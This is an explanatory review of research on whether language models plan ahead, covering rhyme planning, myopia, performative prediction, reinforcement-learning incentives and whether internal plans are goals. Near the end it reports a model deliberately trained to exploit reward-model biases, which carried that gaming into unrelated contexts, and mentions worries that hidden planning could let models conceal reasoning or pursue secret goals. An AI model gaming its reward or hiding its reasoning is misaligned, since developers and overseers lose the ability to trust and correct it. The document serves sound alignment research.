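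In one problem, the program had to sort pairs of values by the second value, which is item 1 in Python's numbering. After writing "sorted(marks", the model normally adds a comma and then an instruction to sort by item 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active at "sorted". When Nainani and colleagues subtracted it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. The comma is useful only if a sorting instruction follows, so the model seems to write it in preparation for that instruction.

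Another example from Nainani and colleagues is much less convincing. The model computed a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they trace a plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the words that specify what to find, and attention can't use later words, so this feature can't be a plan for that formula. Subtracting it still changed the program, so the procedure can evidently label a feature as planning when it has some other role. Repeating the test with random features of similar strength would show how often this happens.

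### Before and after instruction tuning

Most of these results come from tuned models, so they don't show whether pretraining alone produces the ability. One reason it might not is that, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, a model trained with teacher forcing receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun, even if it failed to predict "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more. But pretraining does penalise the model for predicting the wrong article, which provides some reward for working out the noun early.

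Several studies compare base models with their tuned versions:

| Test | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "an" (Qwen-3) | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Choosing "is" (Qwen-3) | Low recall | High recall in larger models |
| Rhyming (four model families) | Generally worse | Generally better |
| Steering at the line break (Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B) | Works | Works |
| Code problems labelled as planning (Gemma-2-2B) | Solves 7 of 13 | Solves 13 of 13 |
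| Code problems labelled as improvisation (Gemma-2-2B) | Solves 11 of 11 | Solves 11 of 11 |

The result for "an" is good evidence that models don't need instruction tuning to choose an article that fits the coming noun. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the opposite result for "is" to the emphasis on mathematics in tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the base models already worked out the right number and still chose the wrong verb. Tuning seems to have improved how they use the number, which is the part that involves planning. These comparisons measure only what the models write, so they don't show whether the base models rely on the same features as the tuned ones.

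The base models that Maar and colleagues tested on rhyme also beat chance in the regeneration test. Tuned models generally scored higher on the group's measures, including how much steering changed the predictions for the words before the rhyme. In question answering, steering affected tuned models more when the question suited both nouns, but there was no clear pattern when the question strongly suggested one of them.

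The code results need more care because Nainani and colleagues chose problems that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could only match it or do worse. Still, all six of the base model's failures were on planning problems. If failures were equally likely on any of the 24 problems, this would happen only about 1% of the time, but planning problems may simply be harder.

The features give some idea of why the base model failed. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features promoting both the "2" and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the right formula. On a problem about arranging digits into the largest possible number, the tuned model prepared to sort the digits, while the base model prepared to use Python's "max" function and failed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning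 rather than creating it. This conclusion fits these cases but depends on a procedure that can mislabel features.

### More planning or more predictable text?

Tuned models could also score higher because their text is easier to predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. When a tuned model continued its own text, its top prediction had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model continuing its own.

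They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. When each model wrote its own text, the probes did better on the tuned model. But probes on the base model also predicted the tuned model's text better than probes on the tuned model predicted the base model's text. So at least part of the tuned model's advantage comes from the text it writes rather than from more planning.

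Tuned models also repeat themselves across separate responses. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of them on average. They interpret these repeated passages as an implicit blueprint that helps the model organise a long response. But a model that had learned a stock answer would repeat itself in the same way, and they didn't test whether an early representation of a repeated passage causes it to appear.

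The tuned models had become worse at predicting other text, including conversations with chat assistants, and further training on that text didn't fully restore their accuracy. A model can therefore score better on lookahead for its own output while getting worse at next-token prediction in general.

### What this means for pure predictors

Another complication in comparisons with recent base models is that their pretraining text may include the output of tuned chatbots. GPT-2 avoids this problem because OpenAI released it in 2019, before such chatbots existed, and trained it only to predict the next token. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* examines how GPT-2 Large continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" after a similar sentence about a pear. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

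In the post, patching a single layer-31 neuron from the "apple" run into the "lemon" run restored half of the original difference between the scores for "an" and "a". Patching also suggested that information about "apple" reaches the word "picked" by about layer 26, before this neuron acts. The task is easier than the one about the accountant because "apple" is already in the prompt. GPT-2 was also far from reliable at it, making "an" its top prediction only 1,500 times in a sample where the word occurred 12,000 times. But the experiment shows that next-token training on human text can teach a model to choose an article that fits the noun that will probably follow.

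The evidence for longer plans is weaker in models trained only to predict text. The base versions of two Gemma models use rhyme information at the line break, but that information may be only a rhyme sound, not a chosen word. The best example of a model choosing a word and preparing a line for it is still "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model is tuned, so the result can't show that prediction alone produces such plans. The weaker results in base models don't rule this out, because those models are probably much smaller. Suppressing a planned rhyme word in the base and tuned versions of the same large model would separate the effects of tuning and size.

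## Does looking ahead give a predictor a reason to influence the text?

A model that works out "accountant" before it writes "an" is using lookahead to predict the next word more accurately. A model could also use lookahead to make its own later predictions easier, by favouring a next word that leads to text that is easy to predict over one that leads to text that is hard to predict. A base model that did this would support the fourth claim, because it would be using lookahead for something other than predicting what a human author would write.

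### Two meanings of "non-myopic"

Researchers use "non-myopic" both for preparing for later tokens, as in pre-caching, and for influencing them. A model influences the text when it chooses a token because that makes later tokens easier to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls a model "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own outputs. The paper describes the difference between preparation and influence as one of the most common sources of confusion in this area.

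This confusion led to a long argument in 2022 about an experiment in *Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022). One commenter argued that GPT-3 isn't myopic because it gives "a" a higher probability than "an" when the next word will be "tiger". Murphy and Kinniment agreed that the model was inferring a later word but still called it myopic, because the inference served only to predict the article. They would have called it non-myopic if it had accepted a higher loss on the article to get a lower loss on the animal.

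*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses "myopic" in a similar way, to describe a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. A model can therefore look many words ahead and still be myopic in this sense.

### The loss on two tokens

A small example shows which of the two behaviours pretraining rewards. An author writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A is followed by one of four equally likely tokens, while B is always followed by the same token.

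Suppose a model has learned exactly what follows A and B, and gives A a probability of q. With logarithms to base 2, which measure the loss in bits, its average loss on the author's text is

L(q) = −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q) + 0.6 × 2

The last term is the loss from predicting one of four equally likely tokens, which is 2 bits whenever the author has written A. It doesn't contain q, because the model's prediction can't change what the author wrote. The loss is therefore lowest when q is 0.6, the true probability, however hard the text after A is to predict.

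If we instead let the model write both tokens and score it on its own text, its average loss is

S(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + q × 2

Now the last term does depend on q. The model can avoid the hard guess by not writing A, and the loss falls to zero if it always writes B. Here is how a calibrated model compares with one that is biased towards B:

| Model | Probability of B | Loss on the author's text | Loss on its own samples |
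|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.4 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Biased | 0.9 | 3.25 | 0.67 |

On the author's text, the bias raises the loss on the first token by 1.08 bits and does not lower it on the second. Only the scoring in the last column rewards influence, and pretraining instead scores predictions on the author's text. Under teacher forcing, the off-diagonal gradient terms therefore reward preparation but not influence.

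A model could also influence the text by leaving notes for itself. Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, imagines a system that has to output two Fibonacci numbers in a row, where the part that produces the second is too small to compute it alone. The first part could write the tenth number, 55, as 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. The second part could then add 34 and 55 to get the eleventh. But in training the second part reads the true 55, without the hidden digits, so the trick doesn't help it and makes the first prediction less accurate.

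### Predictions that change what they predict

This argument assumes that the text doesn't depend on the model, but many predictions affect what they predict. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely read economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*.

Three economists answered him in the 1950s. Suppose publishing a forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ), so it comes true when published. Several forecasts may do this, and accuracy alone doesn't favour one over another.

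Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. If D(θ) is the data that results from deploying a model θ, and φ is the model in use now, the loss of θ after its deployment splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first part learning (doing well on the data as it is) and the part in brackets steering (moving the data towards something easier). In the two-token example, let φ be the calibrated model and θ the biased one. The biased model's 0.67 bits are then 3.25 from learning and −2.58 from steering. It predicts the author worse than the calibrated model does, but changing the text lowers its loss by more than this.

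Good predictions don't rule out influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that influence the data they predict while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Suppose traders ask a model to predict a stock's price a year from now and act on the answer. If the model takes this into account, it might predict a fall that happens only because the prediction makes people sell. Even a model that is myopic in their sense could do this, since a single prediction can affect its own outcome. They worry that such a predictor would favour very predictable worlds, and note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a well-known treatment of the same worry.

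However, ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this behaviour, because the training text is fixed. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining doesn't penalise it either, because the training data contains no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. What the model would do when people act on its answers therefore depends on how it generalises.

One remedy they discuss is asking what would happen if a random number had determined that nobody would read the answer. They are generally pessimistic about it, partly because other AI systems might still guess what the answer would have been and act on that guess.

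### When a model's output becomes training data

Text written by language models now ends up in the training data of later ones, so the data is no longer fully independent of the models. This doesn't move training from the middle column of the table to the last one. If the next model learns only from the biased model's text, it will give B a probability of 0.9, because that is how often B occurs in its data. Training doesn't push the probability any higher, since it still treats each sample as fixed text.

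The new model therefore inherits the bias without adding to it. If half of the training text comes from the author and half from the previous model, the probability of B falls from 0.9 to 0.65, then to 0.525, and eventually back toward 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. When all the data comes from the model itself, every value of q in the example is stable, but only q = 0 gives the lowest loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability. Converging to stability does not guarantee finding the data that is easiest to predict, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods of this kind end at the model with the highest loss after deployment.

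Selecting which texts to train on can change this. If developers generate many texts and train the next model only on those that score well on some measure, that model learns to write more texts like them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how much the learning method matters. Their predictor had to guess two random numbers at each step, and the best guess for both was zero. But if its second guess was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step, so a worse guess at one step made the next step easier.

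Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a predictor and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often learned to guess above 0.5, even though the loss function hadn't changed. Gradient descent adjusted each guess only for its immediate error, but the selection step compared whole predictors by results that their earlier guesses had affected.

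Moving the copies between environments, so that one copy's guess made the next guess easier for a different copy, largely removed the behaviour. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy but also made users' interests change faster.

Developers of language models also select among training runs. Influencing the text still gives a model no advantage if they compare the runs by loss on a fixed set of human texts, but it can if they compare what the models write.

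### How reinforcement learning differs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a whole response and receives a reward R for it. A standard way to improve the average reward is to follow the gradient

∇E[R] = E[R × Σₜ ∇ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)]

Here the same reward multiplies the term for every token, including the first. Tokens that tend to begin well-rewarded responses become more probable, even if they help only through the tokens that follow. This creates a direct incentive to influence later text, which teacher forcing does not.

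The model steers the text towards whatever earns the reward. In the two-token example, a reward for predictable text would push it towards B, and a reward for variety would push it towards A. In a more realistic case from Murphy and Kinniment, a developer penalises false statements more heavily than evasive ones, so the model might learn to be vague when a question is difficult. It would then choose a vague opening because that avoids a risky statement later, not because a human author would most likely have written it.

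Pretraining may still supply much of the ability to look ahead. In the discussion under *Steering Behaviour*, one commenter argues that some of what a pretrained model computes about the next token already amounts to predictions about later ones, and that reinforcement learning mainly finds these predictions and uses them to raise the reward. On this view, reinforcement learning adds a reason to use lookahead to influence the text. This seems plausible, but the commenter offers no experiment to support it.

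### Influence that training doesn't reward

A network can learn behavior that its developers didn't mean to encourage. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. They trained systems only on immediate reward, so the systems should have learned never to cooperate. But with Q-learning, a common training method, the system kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

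The cause was a misleading correlation rather than foresight. A system that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its cooperative moves tend to coincide with high rewards from the earlier moves. Pretraining on fixed human text can't produce this error, because the model's outputs don't affect the text. But the example shows that training only on immediate results doesn't guarantee that a system will behave as if only those results mattered.

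Imitation is a more ordinary reason for a language model to write text that works toward a goal. People choose their words to persuade, reassure or sell, and a model that continues a sales letter accurately will write sentences that lead up to the sale. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* attributes such aims to the simulated writer rather than to the model predicting that writer.

This makes behavioural tests hard to interpret. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a forum post, proposes running the cooperation game on pretrained language models. If researchers explain the game in a prompt, a model might cooperate because it is imitating a sensible player, so the post suggests fine-tuning the model on immediate reward within the game instead. A commenter suggests using an invented language to get far from anything the model could imitate. The post reports no results.

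### Tests on language models

In an early attempt at a direct test, Murphy and Kinniment (2022) asked models to choose at random between two options, A and B. One was a friendly greeting and the other contained insults and conspiracy theories. The letters are neutral, so a preference for the friendly option's letter might show that the model was avoiding the text that would follow the other letter.

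Across 1,088 such prompts, the four base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which are fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, favoured the friendly option. The difference disappeared on control prompts where both options were friendly or both were offensive.

But Murphy and Kinniment later realised that this doesn't establish influence. Both options were already in the prompt, and a model could have learned to avoid a letter next to offensive text without considering what comes after it. The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had trained most of these InstructGPT models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated samples.

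They planned a follow-up to compare prompts where the letter is a complete answer with prompts where the model would have to repeat the whole option. A stronger preference in the second case would suggest that the later text matters. As a commenter objected, though, even that result could occur without the model trying to influence the text, because a model that accurately predicts a polite assistant would also avoid the offensive option.

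Murphy and Kinniment also suggested a test for base models, much like the two-token example. Suppose "this" comes before an ordinary word 9,999 times in the training text, and once before a strange symbol followed by a long run of the letter "a". A model that gives the symbol much more than a one in 10,000 chance after "this" would be favouring text that is easy to predict. They expected GPT-3 to pass, and noted that suitable cases would be hard to find in a huge training set.

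Such a test would have to use the model's own probabilities, because the software that picks tokens can on its own favour predictable text. Beam search, for example, looks for the most probable sequence instead of choosing one token at a time. In the two-token example, B followed by its certain successor has a probability of 0.4, while A followed by any particular token has only 0.15. Beam search would therefore choose B even with a perfectly calibrated model.

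Newer studies provide indirect evidence by measuring both losses in the table. A model's average loss on its own samples is its entropy. If base models tended to produce text that is easy to predict, their entropy should be lower than their loss on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the two for base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems.

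They found instead that the models predicted their own text less well than human text, and that the gap grew as the models wrote more. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported this kind of drift in GPT-2. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally writes a rare token, which creates an unfamiliar context in which it makes further errors. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones on ordinary text.

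This is good evidence against a strong pull towards predictable text in base models, but accumulating errors raise the entropy and could hide a slight one.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy while raising the loss on human text, and that the largest tuned models have too little entropy. This is the same pattern as in the biased model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and reports that tuning typically reduces it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

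Predictable text may only be a by-product of tuning, though. Rewarding a clear, polite style would make the output more uniform even if nothing in the model favoured predictability itself. The same paper found that a short opening in the style of a tuned model quickly lowers a base model's branching factor. The base model seems to recognise a predictable kind of text and continue it, as an accurate predictor should.

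Two studies from 2026 don't settle the matter. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the branching factor typically declines as models write, whereas Cao and colleagues found rising entropy in base models. The reason for the difference is unclear. Human text can also become slightly easier to predict as the context grows, so a decline indicates influence only if it is larger than the decline in comparable human text. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) found less entropy per word in text from two AI services than in a corpus of natural American speech, but many other factors could explain that difference.

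A preference for predictable continuations can make a model more accurate. Cao and colleagues prove that, in theory, lowering the probability of tokens that lead to erratic text can correct a model's excess entropy without raising its loss on human text. The procedure requires an estimate of how unpredictable the text after each candidate token will be.

Researchers could use the same estimates to test for influence more directly. They could compare a base model's probability for each token with how often people write it in similar contexts, then check whether the model tends to give too much probability to tokens whose continuations are easy to predict. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

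## Does an internal plan amount to a goal of the model's own?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote the line ending in that word. If a person did this, we would say they had the goal of ending the line with "rabbit", but people can also plan on someone else's behalf. A speechwriter can plan how a politician's speech will end without sharing the politician's aims, and a language model that predicts human writing could be in a similar position. A plan is evidence of the model's own goal only if it has features that predicting a planner wouldn't produce.

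### Search and an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a goal by what happens inside the system. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Training likewise searches for weights that lower the loss, and the resulting network may or may not run a search of its own.

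They call the objective that such a network uses its mesa-objective, and distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is the one a system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because any behaviour can be described as perfectly achieving the objective of behaving that way.

A search has to produce candidates and score them. Claude had two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines each word would lead to. Features for the rhyme sound could have brought up both words by association. The chess network Leela comes closer to a search, because the follow-ups to two rival moves both seem to affect its choice.

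Even if Claude did search, the objective would be something like "a word that rhymes with 'grab it' and suits a hungry man". This objective comes from the prompt and lasts for one line. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns about objectives that persist when the situation changes. In one of its examples, a system is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which.

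Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective of this kind, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The couplet gives a reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because a model could run a new search for every line it writes, with objectives that have nothing in common.

### Would the model act differently if its words had different effects?

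Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test that doesn't depend on finding a search. A system is an agent if it would change its way of acting when its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

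0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If someone changes the game so that the cheese is usually on the left, going right finds it only 30% of the time. A mouse that has learned of the change will go left, but a rock that happens to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

A similar change for the couplet would be to say in the prompt that, in the poem's dialect, "rabbit" no longer rhymes with "grab it". A capable model would probably plan a different ending. But a model that only predicted the text would do the same, because a poet writing in that dialect would choose a different word. If a model passes this version of the test, we therefore learn little about whose goal the plan serves.

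Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only when combined with its creation process. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since the finished network is fixed but training would have produced a different one if its actions had had different effects.

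A base model's plans seem to adapt in this way through changes in what people write. If English pronunciation changed, poets would write different couplets, and a model trained on those couplets would plan different rhymes. Only reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the effects of its own words, so the plans of a tuned model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku may reflect what earned reward as well as what poets do. Finding "rabbit" at the line break doesn't show how much each contributed.

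### Measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to turn these ideas into numbers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For one choice among n options, the measure is

maximum over skill levels of E[log p(choice) − log(1/n)]

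where p(choice) is the probability that an imperfect goal-seeker with a given level of skill would make the same choice. Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal-seeker that predicts it best also does so 80% of the time, and the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

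MacDermott and colleagues prove that, on their measure of goal-directedness, a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. A model in pretraining therefore scores zero for the later text. When a model writes its own text, the measure has the opposite problem, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very insightful. This applies to the word "rabbit", since it is part of that text.

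A more useful target would lie outside the text, such as whether a reader buys a product. But another of their theorems limits what such a measurement could show. If a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. A writer affects the reader only through the text, so the text could score high whether it is the writer's final aim or a means to something else.

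The paper also reports that, in a small grid world, the score for reaching the goal fell as the researchers made the goal easier to reach. Many ways of acting succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. Likewise, a rhyme is weaker evidence that the model was aiming for it when the couplet's subject already favours that rhyme.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a definition that is easier to compute. It counts a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few outcomes. They test it in toy environments and discuss how researchers might apply it to language models.

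*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates pursuing a goal from being able to achieve it. The paper measures how fully models use their relevant abilities when given a goal. It compares this with psychologists' tests of human persistence, such as anagram puzzles that sometimes have no solution. In the couplet example, suppose a model can list words that rhyme with "grab it" and write a sensible line ending in any of them. If it still often fails to rhyme, it isn't fully using its abilities for that goal.

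A high score would show that the model works hard at a goal from the prompt, not that it has a goal of its own. A low score can also be informative. Karvonen's chess model, trained on human games, played worse than it could when the board suggested weak players. That is a poor way to win but a reasonable prediction of what such players would do.

### Whose plan is it?

The case against reading a goal into the planned rhyme goes roughly like this:

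1. People who write couplets often choose a rhyme before they write the line.
2. A model predicts their couplets better if it works out the likely rhyme and how the line will lead up to it.
3. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so a large enough model may learn to do this.
4. A plan inside the model is therefore what we should expect if the model only predicts, and the aim behind the plan belongs to the author it predicts.

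The opening premise is stronger than necessary. A poet might write a bad line, find a rhyme and then rewrite the beginning. The finished line would still lead up to its ending, and a model could learn from that.

Good prediction does not always require a representation of the author's plan, though some versions of the argument rest on the premise that it does. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, it answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Some of the features behind "habit" responded to sounds, and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last token. So a model can write a passable couplet without planning it, and the premise should be only that a plan helps.

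If it does help, finding a plan is weak evidence that the model has its own goal. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of a goal = old odds × P(plan | own goal) / P(plan | only predicts)

Suppose we would expect to find the plan 90% of the time in a model with its own goals and 80% of the time in one that only predicts. Finding it would then multiply the odds that the model has its own goals by only 1.125. These numbers are illustrative, but the odds would change little whenever the two probabilities are close. For the same reason, a plan that prediction alone could explain isn't evidence against a goal.

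The claim that the aim belongs to the author is harder to interpret, because no human wrote Claude's line about the rabbit. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character, and the base model as a simulator that can produce many characters. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own. The "author" of the couplet would then be a character whose next words the model predicts.

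They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object at the start, so if the player regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object. The planned rhyme fits this comparison less well, since Claude did represent particular words in advance. But a model that switches to "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit" seems to have a short list of possible endings rather than a firm commitment to one.

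Shanahan and colleagues reason from how base models work and don't test their view experimentally. They concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the chatbot can affect the world, for example by sending email. A character that plans a fraud and emails the victim does the same harm whether or not the model underneath has goals. The difference still matters because we would expect a goal of the model's own to persist when the conversation changes, while a character may disappear.

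### What the features and circuits add

Some findings about the models' internals fit the predictive account. The "green" feature that researchers injected while Claude was writing poems seems to be an ordinary feature for its word, like the "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found. It responds to "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelt. These experiments show no sign of a special kind of feature for things the model is trying to bring about.

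However, a goal wouldn't necessarily need a special kind of feature. A thermostat's target temperature is an ordinary number, and it is a target only because of how the rest of the device uses it. So how the word "rabbit" affects the line matters more than what kind of feature represents it.

Hanna and Ameisen describe piecemeal planning, with different circuits for different tasks. We would also expect this pattern if models learn to plan wherever planning improves prediction most. It is weaker evidence against a lasting goal, because one goal can require many separate skills, as when a person who wants to win an election writes speeches, raises money and studies maps.

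### Could predicting planners produce a planner?

Predicting a text may take abilities that the writer never used. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list where each entry is a product of two primes followed by the primes. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that processes the text from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model has to predict one word at a time.

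This affects the claim that the plan belongs to the author. If a poet found a rhyme by trying several drafts, a model that works out the same rhyme at the line break isn't copying the poet's method. The model has its own machinery for planning, and it could in principle become better at planning than the people it learned from. But being able to plan doesn't imply having a goal. Yudkowsky himself compares the predictor to an actress who can predict a person's errors and act them out without being prone to them herself.

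One commenter on the post pointed out that we can infer little about what a particular system will learn from what would minimise its loss. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only to rebut the idea that models trained on human text can't exceed human ability. Another commenter argued that even an extremely capable text predictor might be harmless, because text written to manipulate people and take over the world would be a prediction error if no human author would have written it. The reply was that this assumes training produces a system that does what its developers were training it to do.

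That assumption can fail. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, as Hubinger and colleagues note, yet some people choose not to have children. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues more generally that the label "next-token predictor" confuses levels of description. At the level where an AI predicts tokens, people predict what they will sense next, and people have goals. This is a good reply to the claim that the training task rules out goals by definition. But people's predictions also guide their actions, and evolution selected for the results of those actions, whereas pretraining doesn't select for the results of the model's words.

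The more practical worry is that later training could lead a model to use its planning mechanisms for a different purpose. Nainani and colleagues share the concern about secret goals and add that hidden planning could let models conceal their reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen recommend monitoring such planning as models grow.

An experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows that later training can create an aim that spans unrelated subjects. The study that found "rabbit" in Claude also examined a model trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. When asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added a second rhyme about the task itself. After listing law schools, it often told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime. It had not been trained to exploit either of these two biases.

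Features representing the biases of reward models were active in every conversation with the assistant. Suppressing them reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%, and the share of responses that advised calling the emergency services from 42% to 6%. This is much closer to a goal of the model's own than a planned rhyme is, because the same target helps explain behaviour in unrelated contexts.

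Even here, not all the behaviour came from the shared target. The model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, for example, mostly because of a simpler tendency to mention chocolate near recipes. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. The worry about redirected plans depends on the model reusing planning machinery from pretraining, and the experiment doesn't show that it did.

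### Findings that would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts make different predictions when an aim of the model's own would conflict with accurate prediction. These are some cases in which a base model could reveal the difference:

| Case | If the model only predicts | If it has an aim of its own |
|---|---|---|
| A poet whose earlier couplets all fail to rhyme | It plans fewer rhymes | It may keep planning rhymes, at a cost in accuracy |
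| A scene between two characters with opposite aims | It plans for each character | It shifts both characters' words towards the same result |
| A recipe, a program and a letter by different authors | Its targets vary with the text | The same target appears in all three |
| Researchers remove the suspected goal features | It predicts human text worse or no better | It may predict human text better |

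No single row would settle the question. A model might keep rhyming for the bad poet by ordinary mistake, because almost every couplet in its training data rhymes. Removing a feature could improve accuracy simply because the feature was faulty. The best evidence for a goal would be a target that a model pursues across unrelated contexts, even though it consistently loses predictive accuracy by doing so, and that it pursues by a different route when researchers block the usual one. Plans that change with the author and disappear when they stop helping prediction would favour the deflationary account.

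For tuned models, a loss of accuracy on human text is much weaker evidence of a goal of the model's own, because developers trained these models to write differently from most people. A consistent target may also be one the developers intended, such as being helpful. A better test would be whether a suspected goal explains behaviour that the training reward does not.

A goal of the model's own might not show up in any particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the hidden state that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a suggestion, and then tracing which features caused it. If the same features caused refusals, code and advice, researchers could suppress them and see whether all three changed in the same way.
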